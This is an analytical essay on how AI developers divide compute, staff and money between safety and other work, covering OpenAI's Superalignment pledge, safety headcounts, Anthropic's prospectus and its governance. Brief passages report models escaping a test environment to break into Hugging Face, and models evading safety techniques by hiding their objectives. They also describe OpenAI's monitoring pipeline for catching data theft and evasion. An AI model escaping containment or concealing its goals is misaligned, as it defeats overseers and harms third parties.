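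In 2021, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation stated that the company's public benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". A later version replaced the ending with "for the long term benefit of humanity". It would be hard to name a decision that one version allows and the other forbids, though the new wording may suggest more concern with distant risks.

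### OpenAI's public vocabulary

Wilfley and colleagues studied OpenAI's wording on a larger scale. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted them in texts from December 2015 to July 2025. They then read the articles that mentioned ethics, and did the same for OpenAI's research publications.

Of the 424 articles on OpenAI's website, 16 (3.8 percent) contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most announced the hiring of a chief compliance officer whose title at Uber had included "ethics". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. Such words appeared in 17.2 percent of OpenAI's publications, and two of the three publications that used them most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI uses the language of ethics mainly with academic readers, and that their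 results show significant ethics-washing.

The counts alone cannot support that last conclusion, because the study did not examine what OpenAI did. A company could behave well without using the word "ethics". The yearly totals also depend on how much OpenAI published, since Wilfley and colleagues did not divide them by the total number of words. Some words also changed meaning over the period. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action, but by 2023 it more often meant rules for people.

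Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI began writing far more about safety, but a smaller share of that writing was about alignment. Its articles used "alignment" 57 times in 2022 and 40 times in 2024, while uses of "safe" and its variants rose more than tenfold from 64. The growth of OpenAI's website can't explain a change this large. Wilfley and colleagues found that by 2024 "safety" had spread to phrases about testing, compliance and committees.

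## Where companies' compute, staff and money go

In July 2023, as it was starting to write much more about safety, OpenAI also made a numerical promise about resources. People still disagree about whether it has kept that promise, though a number ought to be easier to check than a phrase like "responsible development".

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's task was to find a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no solution yet and hoped to find one within four years.

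OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to speed the research up. Training methods at the time relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, and people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

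At the top of the announcement, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it restates the promise, saying it will dedicate the 20 percent to superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". It calls the new team its main bet but expects many other teams to contribute.

### What a fifth could amount to

The words "secured to date" limited the promise to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while its total compute kept growing. It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread that amount over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

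Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total doubled every year. If it kept 20 units on alignment, alignment's share would fall from 20 percent to 1.25 percent (20 units out of 1,600) over four years. The table gives the average share over those years for this case and for a total that doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario.

| Meaning of the promise | Average share if total compute doubles every year | Average share if it doubles every six months |
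| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units in use for all four years | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 units in use for all four years | 0.9% | 0.1% |

In three of these four cases, OpenAI could keep its promise by using less than 1 percent of its compute. Most people who heard "20 percent" probably imagined a much larger share.

Outsiders would find the third schedule the hardest to check. If the team got 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years, OpenAI would have to provide the other 14 to 17 percent in the year ending July 2027, and nobody could prove before then that it had broken its commitment.

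### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all said it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

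In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In May 2024, ten months into the four-year project, Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

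The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. A shortage from the start would suggest that nobody had planned to fund the promise, while a later decline would suggest that the promise depended on Sutskever's influence. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute.

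Kahn's sources were anonymous, and researchers at an AI company nearly always want more chips than they get. Still, about six people gave much the same account, and Leike supported part of it under his own name. OpenAI, which could have settled the matter by publishing one figure, did not respond to Kahn's questions.

### OpenAI's reply

In a letter to Altman dated 22 July 2024 and published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five senators first asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

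OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was keeping the promise. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant it for safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV (2024) quoted.

| Statement | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement, opening lines | Compute secured by July 2023 | The new team's effort | Not stated |
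| Announcement, later passage | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon was partly right, because the announcement said that other teams would contribute. But it also said that the new team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The 20 percent was for superintelligence alignment, and extending the promise to all AI safety lets OpenAI count work it was already doing when it made the promise.

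Read literally, Altman's post commits OpenAI to much more than the announcement does, because it doesn't limit the pledge to compute already secured. Kwon's letter includes that limit and is probably the better guide to what OpenAI meant.

Fairly strong evidence shows that OpenAI gave the Superalignment team far less than the announcement led people to expect. Whether it broke the promise depends on which wording applies and on what it does by July 2027. The refusals still support the conduct claim, because OpenAI's promise seems to have had little effect on its quarterly budgets.

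### The cost of watching models

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, which is easy to confuse with the first. A month earlier, models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then extended its monitoring of models in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, meaning the compute used to run models rather than to adjust them through training.

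The monitoring starts with small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which search the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The most serious cases trigger an alert to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

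OpenAI uses about 20 units of compute to monitor every 100, so monitoring takes about 17 percent of the combined 120. Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute must be smaller, because not all of that compute is monitored. If 10 of every 100 units were monitored, monitoring would add 2 units, or about 2 percent of the total.

Monitoring is a real cost to OpenAI, which said it would not bill customers for it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But the compute spent on monitoring is an odd measure of priorities, because it rises with the amount of risky work to monitor. A company that doubled its training of dangerous models would also double its compute for monitoring them. It would then seem to give safety a higher priority, although its models were no better protected.

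### Restrictions that free compute for other work

Safety rules can also change how a company uses its chips without much reducing the total that goes to capability work. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that Astra, its strongest model at the time, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a week, the allocation of chips for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

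These figures imply that the other models had been using roughly three times as much of this compute as Astra, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for the chips, and that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The restriction may still have made OpenAI safer, since Astra was the model the company was worried about, but it moved hardly any compute away from training.

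The Astra runs are also hard to classify. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures. These runs could count as training, because they trained a model, or as safety, because of their purpose.

### Counting safety staff

Staff should be easier to count than chips, because job titles are often public. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. These figures come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of Olson's column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful.

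About 200 of the 373 people worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. The average is 3.4 percent, but the share therefore varies widely between companies. Mentat also objects that the count doesn't define safety work, and the definition can greatly change the result.

| Count | Date | Who counts as safety staff | People at OpenAI |
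| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn | May 2024 | Remaining members of the Superalignment team | About 25 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers | 15 |
| Mentat, on Olson's count | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, otherwise undefined | About 200 |

The second row comes from a survey of the whole field, which estimated that 604 people did technical AI safety work full time, including 30 at Google DeepMind. Its author based the estimates partly on companies' research plans and publications, included only teams working full time on safety or interpretability (the study of how models work inside), and acknowledged that the company figures might be too low. OpenAI's safety staff is unlikely to have grown from 15 to 200 in about a year. Most of the difference probably comes from whom each figure includes, since the larger one may cover people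 who build misuse filters or test models before release.

Nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) had left by August 2024, according to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

A safety team's share of staff can shrink because the rest of the company grows. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770 by about the end of 2023. A team of 25 would have been 6.7 percent of the smaller company and 3.2 percent of the larger one. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its 2023 compute to a problem whose main team made up about a thirtieth of its staff. Most employees of an AI company don't run experiments, so compute and staff can give very different safety shares for the same company.

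### What companies are hiring for

Job advertisements give some idea of what the other 96.6 percent of employees do. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs open at leading developers in early March 2026 by type of work. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

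| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI had 21 job openings for designing its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3 percent of its total. That implies about 700 openings, including roughly 200 in sales and 50 in research.

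The analysis has no category for safety. Some safety jobs will be among the research openings, and others may be in engineering or policy, so the 7 and 12 percent can't serve as upper limits on the share of openings that are safety jobs. Job listings also don't show how many people a company employs or will hire. One listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none.

In early 2026 much of the hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic was for work with customers, which complicates the claim that investment follows capability. A sales engineer who helps a bank use an existing model does neither capability work nor safety work. Dividing safety staff by all staff therefore compares safety mostly with the rest of the business, and the share falls whenever a company opens a sales office. A better test of the claim is to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of capability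 researchers. If 3.4 percent of a company's staff worked on safety and 30 percent on capability, that ratio would be about one to nine, whereas the ratio of safety staff to all other staff would be about one to twenty-eight.

Headcounts are also becoming a less reliable measure of how much safety research a company does, because AI now does part of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. A safety team with few people and many agents could do more than a larger team without agents, so the amount of safety research depends increasingly on how much compute each researcher may use.

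### Published papers

In the publication count described earlier, in which an AI model sorted 378 titles from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety's share was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. Surprisingly, it was clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

Part of Anthropic's decline may not be real. The count covered the research page of Anthropic's main website, but Anthropic publishes many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog. The missing posts included a study of lie-detection techniques and the results of a trial in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated the alignment of each other's models. Anthropic may also have started writing more about its products without doing less safety research. Google DeepMind's share is hard to compare with the others' because the company publishes a lot of scientific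 work that has little to do with its chatbots.

A more basic problem is that publication counts can overstate safety's share of a company's research. Companies keep most of their best capability research secret because it would help competitors, but they lose much less by publishing safety research. Suppose Northmere, the invented company, finishes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects in a year. If it publishes nine of the capability projects and all ten safety projects, a reader who counts the papers would put its safety share at 53 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent.

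A trend can mislead in the same way. If Northmere published less of its capability research without changing the research itself, its published safety share would rise. OpenAI's rising share might reflect more safety work, more secrecy or both. Publication counts help show which safety problems a company studies, but they are poor evidence of how it divides its resources.

### What a percentage point costs

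Staff and compute can both be measured in dollars, but a safety budget can grow in dollars while shrinking as a share of total spending. OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on compute for safety in 2025 and doubled that in 2026, the share would have fallen from about 3 percent to 2 percent. A company spokesperson could truthfully say this compute budget for safety had doubled, while a critic could point to the one-third cut in its share.

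The absolute amount of compute for safety research and its share of the company's total are useful for different questions. The absolute amount matters for whether a research project can go ahead, because the project needs a certain amount of compute whatever the rest of the company spends. The share matters more if the danger grows along with capability work, because safety research then has to keep up.

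Spending also varies widely between employees. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but the gap between the two researchers is more than elevenfold, which a headcount doesn't show. If safety researchers were mostly near the median and capability researchers near the top, safety's share of spending would be far below its share of staff. The reverse is also possible, because OpenAI's figures don't separate the two groups.

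### Work that serves both ends

Every count so far has depended on someone deciding what safety work is, and the overlap between safety and capability work makes that hard.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The adjusted model insults its users less often and is less likely to explain how to make a bomb. It also follows instructions much better, which is why people will pay for it.

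*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) cites this technique as a case where progress on alignment was "very intertwined with general AI progress". Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so the argument suits his employer, but critics of the industry have made it too. His other example is reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, which became possible only when companies built models that reason in writing.

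Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which means that a model tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, which means that it holds to principles such as honesty when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when someone is trying to manipulate it. He calls work on goals "extremely practically relevant" but says he usually means values when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment. The distinction could help in counting what companies spend on alignment, since customers pay directly for goal alignment. But he adds that the boundary can be blurry, because a model has to infer people's values to understand what they want.

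A broad enough definition of safety work could include nearly everything a developer does, so a company could truthfully report that a large share of its work goes to safety. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety research. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. By that logic, even the largest training run is partly a safety project. Pachocki warns that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness, and it would be unfair to suggest that OpenAI counts its training runs as safety research.

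### Testing the tests

A narrower definition could count only work that improves safety by more than general progress would. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* used a method that could help identify such work, and found that the alignment test MT-Bench closely tracks general capability.

They weighted the tests in their capability score using the first principal component, a standard statistical method for finding the single scale on which the models differ most. They then ranked the models twice, once by this score and once by safety test results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

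Agreement between the capability and safety rankings of n models is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If a safety test ranks five models in the same order as their capability, except that the top two change places, D is 2 and the agreement is 90 percent. If the test instead ranks the five models, listed from most to least capable, third, first, fifth, second and fourth, D is 14 and the agreement is 30 percent. That is below Ren and colleagues' 40 percent limit for a low correlation, so a better result on such a test is more likely than a better MT-Bench score to reflect work on safety itself.

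This is more useful for judging a company's claims of progress than for dividing up its budget. The correlation is a property of a test, measured across many models, so it can't show what a particular project contributed. A team might improve its score on a test that tracks capability by removing one dangerous behavior while leaving the model's other abilities unchanged, and it would be a mistake to exclude that work. It could also be a mistake to count a project because its test has a low correlation, since the project might achieve nothing useful outside the test.

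A high correlation also doesn't mean that the property is unimportant. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes in medical advice, patients benefit. But the company would have made this improvement anyway, so it is poor evidence of a special effort on safety.

### One company, three safety shares

Northmere's compute shows how much the definition can matter. The company still gives 60 percent to capability work, 36 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to safety work, but the table breaks these figures down further. Like OpenAI's, its monitors use compute equal to 20 percent of the compute they monitor.

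| Use of compute | Units out of 100 | Narrow definition | Middle definition | Broad definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | 1 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Research on misuse and tests for dangerous abilities | 3 | – | Safety | Safety |
| Monitoring customers' use of its models | 6 | – | – | Safety |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 10 | – | – | Safety |
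| Other capability work | 50 | – | – | – |
| Other work for customers | 30 | – | – | – |
| **Safety share** | **100** | **1%** | **4%** | **20%** |

All three shares are defensible. A researcher worried about superintelligence might use the narrow definition, because ordinary product safeguards may fail against a system that can outwit the people watching it. Someone worried about terrorists misusing today's models would want to include the monitors. The broad definition has the weakest case, because Northmere would train its models to follow instructions even if it cared only about sales. Still, part of that training prevents harm.

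The choice of definition also affects the claim about resources. Under the narrow definition, with nothing else reclassified, Northmere spends 60 times as much compute on capability as on safety. Under the broad one, 10 units of compute count as safety instead of capability, and the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. Northmere's actual use of compute is the same in both cases, but a critic could call the first ratio scandalous and Northmere could present the second as a sign of balance.

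If Northmere promised to devote 20 percent of its compute to "safety efforts across the company", it could keep the promise without moving any compute. If it promised 20 percent for controlling AI much smarter than people, it would have to devote another 19 percent of its compute to that work. If Northmere published the first two columns of the table every year, readers could decide for themselves which rows count as safety and see which had grown.

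## What investors and customers reward

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the document materially misleads them. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, filed one on 26 October 2026, ahead of its November listing on Nasdaq. It had to explain to investors how safety might affect their returns.

The prospectus is less useful for working out what share of its spending Anthropic devotes to safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows AI developers, lists ten main takeaways. Four concern money, and none gives a figure for safety spending.

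### Warnings to investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing describe risks. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

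A warning like this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a disaster if the company disclosed the risk in its prospectus. But few companies tell prospective shareholders that their product might end humanity, and Anthropic couldn't be sure that investors would disregard the warning.

Nolan thought the risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing were perhaps the wildest ever made by a company about to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger a good deal, along with its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Nolan was comparing the warnings with those in other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with what Anthropic has said elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing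 spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else. That is true of most prospectuses, since their legal purpose is to inform investors.

Anthropic also told investors that its position on AI safety could hurt the business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. That plan gives the company a commercial reason to avoid long pauses.

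The commercial reason for caution is reputation. Anthropic has built its brand on the promise that it puts safety ahead of winning, so a serious lapse could drive away customers who believed that promise. Its prospectus lists Amodei's personal reputation among the risks to the business.

### What a delay could cost

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how these two pressures compare. The company reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. A six-week delay to a new model would not put all of the revenue from those weeks at risk, because customers could keep using the older models.

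If 80 percent of the revenue came from models released in the previous six months, those models would earn about $6.3 billion in six weeks. The share lost to a delay would depend on how many customers leave for a rival or put off spending because the next model is late.

| Assumption about a six-week delay | Revenue lost |
| --- | --- |
| A tenth of spending on recent models goes elsewhere | $0.6 billion |
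| A quarter of it goes elsewhere | $1.6 billion |
| All of it goes elsewhere | $6.3 billion |

The last row is an extreme case that would occur only if every customer of the newest models stopped paying on the day the replacement failed to arrive.

Another way to estimate the cost of a delay is to start from revenue growth. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent in three months, or about 2.9 percent a week. If all the growth depends on new models, a delay that pushes it back six weeks would leave revenue about 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. In a quarter that would have brought in $17 billion, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion, and it would keep losing 16 percent each quarter until it caught up. This probably overstates the cost, since some of the growth must come from new customers discovering existing models.

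A safety lapse could cost more than a delay. Suppose an accident would drive away a tenth of Anthropic's customers for a year. At the third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the company would lose $6.8 billion. A delay that costs $1.6 billion would then pay for itself if it made the accident at least 23 percentage points less likely. If the delay cost $0.6 billion, 9 points would be enough.

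Those are large reductions for six weeks of extra work. A company that cared only about revenue would delay for a glaring fault but not for a small chance of catastrophe, as the economic theory of product safety predicts.

### The compute bill

Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the filing, while Mowshowitz put the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably cover different sets of contracts. The smaller is about six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the larger is nearly twelve. OpenAI has a compute budget of $50 billion for 2026.

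Commitments like these make a company's profit sensitive to small changes in sales. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. If a delay cut revenue by $1.6 billion and the compute bill stayed the same, nearly all of that profit would disappear. A $2.7 billion cut would leave the company with a loss. The bill would probably fall a little, because some contracts charge by use, but the company has to pay its leases even when the chips are idle.

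The pressure is also self-reinforcing, because Anthropic needs new revenue to pay for compute, new models to bring in that revenue, and more compute to train those models. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has already ordered.

Anthropic does have money to draw on while it waits. According to the same analysis, it was profitable and had about $131 billion on hand in October, out of $141 billion raised. The analysis attributes an apparent loss of $80 billion to an accounting rule that made Anthropic revalue some notes when its own shares rose. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sale and a private sale alongside it. If the $800 billion were spread evenly over ten years, the $131 billion and $117 billion together would cover the first three years without any revenue.

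So the leases make a long pause much harder for Anthropic than a short one, though they don't force it to release any particular model on a particular day. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. That may make it awkward to ask them for patience about safety too.

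Some of the new shareholders are also Anthropic's suppliers, so slower growth at Anthropic would hurt both their investment and their sales. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance the rent, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google invested about $10 billion, and in return the further financing Anthropic can request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

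### Who can overrule whom

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, who can dismiss a chief executive who gives up too much profit. Anthropic outlines three changes it has made to this arrangement on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

First, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit with its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This protects directors who choose caution, but it hardly compels them to. The law does not specify how much weight each interest gets, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance them.

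Second, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, which it can't sell, that lets its five trustees choose directors.

Third, the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, no matter how many shares other people buy. The business partners who hold most of the Class N stock have almost no votes.

One seat on Anthropic's seven-member board determines the balance of power between the Trust and the shareholders. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Trust elects three directors, and shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee, which the founders will probably control, must agree before that director can join or leave. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)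 credits the Trust with four directors, which is formally correct but omits the founders' likely veto.

| Question | Who decides | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of the directors | The Trust | Nobody, while the Trust exists |
| Three more directors | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 percent | Nobody outside the founders' group |
| The seventh director | The Trust nominates | The board's nominating committee |
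| Dissolving the Trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | Any one founder |
| Releasing a model | Management, under the board | A majority of the board |

The founders seem to have gained influence when Anthropic went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), describes the earlier board, on which the Trust elected four directors and ordinary and preferred shareholders elected the other three. One of the Trust's four seats was vacant in October, and the chief executive could break ties.

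Suppose the founders want to release a model that the Trust's three directors think is dangerous. If the founders' three directors vote for release, the seventh director decides, and the Trust can't replace that director on its own. If the seventh sides with the Trust, the release stops, but the founders can still dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita, who studied the Business Roundtable's statement with Bebchuk, told NPR that founders and employees could in effect ally against the trustees over a safety decision. Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way.

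If instead the founders want to delay and outside shareholders object, the shareholders can't outvote them, and the Trust's directors have no reason to side with the objectors. The structure is therefore much better at shielding cautious founders from investors than at protecting the public when founders are impatient, so whether it is good enough depends on the founders. Mowshowitz expects power to pass to the Trust once enough founders leave, but thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

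Employees also have money at stake, and most are now rich. NPR puts their combined equity at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Each founder has more than $20 billion, so if the total includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is no more than about $17 million. If the share price fell 10 percent, an employee with an average stake would then lose roughly $2 million on paper, though stakes vary widely. Tallarita thinks stakes of this size could affect how staff approach safety decisions. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which should weaken the effect on them, though they may still care how much they can donate.

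OpenAI has the same legal form, but a non-profit foundation controls it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced at the time, the foundation's safety committee could halt a release, and the directors had to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. On paper these rules are stricter than Anthropic's, which let directors weigh profit against safety. They also let one mission-bound body choose the whole board rather than three or four directors.

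The weakness was that OpenAI's foundation and the company it oversees began with almost the same directors, who were largely supervising themselves. Anthropic's trustees are at least separate from its management. OpenAI has not yet had to answer to public shareholders either. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had postponed the listing.

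Neither structure is publicly known to have stopped a release that the company's leaders wanted. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, points out that Anthropic's Trust can't make everyday decisions for the directors or managers. If it disagrees with them, it has to go through the effort of removing directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

### What customers pay for

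Businesses buy most of the expensive AI, so it matters how much extra they will pay for a careful supplier, but no good public survey seems to measure this. A survey in which managers call safety "very important" would not settle it, because they can say so without spending more. Better evidence would be figures on which model companies chose when two had similar ability and price but one had a much stronger safety record.

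Anthropic's sales are consistent with the idea that a reputation for safety attracts customers. Its third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 with it over the previous year also grew more than twelvefold, to over 11,900. Its reputation for caution plainly didn't prevent this growth. But its models also got much better over that year, so the sales figures can't show how much of the growth, if any, came from that reputation.

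The slower growth within the third quarter is a little more informative. Mowshowitz attributes it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly in practical use with those of OpenAI and others. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. This is one writer's explanation, and seasonal habits may also have contributed. If it is right, customers moved some of their spending within weeks because of the models' ability, while Anthropic's reputation for safety stayed much the same.

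Customers can also punish a company for the limits it sets. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could have this effect, since some buyers might want contractual protection in case a supplier in conflict with the government becomes hard to use. Anthropic describes this as a risk and doesn't report how many customers have left.

### What insurers charge for

If insurers charged careless AI developers more, all developers would have a reason to be careful, much as American nuclear operators do because they share liability. This may not be possible for severe AI risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

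That is a policyholder's opinion, not evidence of what insurers do, but it makes sense. An insurer can cover house fires because they rarely happen together and it can estimate their cost from past fires. An AI catastrophe has no such history, and one accident could produce claims from policyholders everywhere at once.

No published premiums appear to show whether insurers give a discount for a good safety framework or a clean audit. The insurer AIG is in the video that Anthropic made for investors, alongside Accenture and the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, but its presence there doesn't show the terms on which it would insure a frontier developer.

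### How the share price moved

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not obviously deter investors. On 17 November, the company expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold them at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). By the time the offering closed, it had sold 1.127 billion shares at that price (Anthropic, 2026). Investors may have bought because of the company's reputation for safety, because they thought the warnings were boilerplate, or because revenue had grown twelvefold.

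A better test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

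The share price rose 7 percent, though it should have fallen if shareholders punished caution. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that rise is worth about $105 billion, dozens of times the revenue the delay seems likely to cost. There are several reasons not to treat that amount as the price investors put on safety.

- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but they could have made its technology look more valuable.
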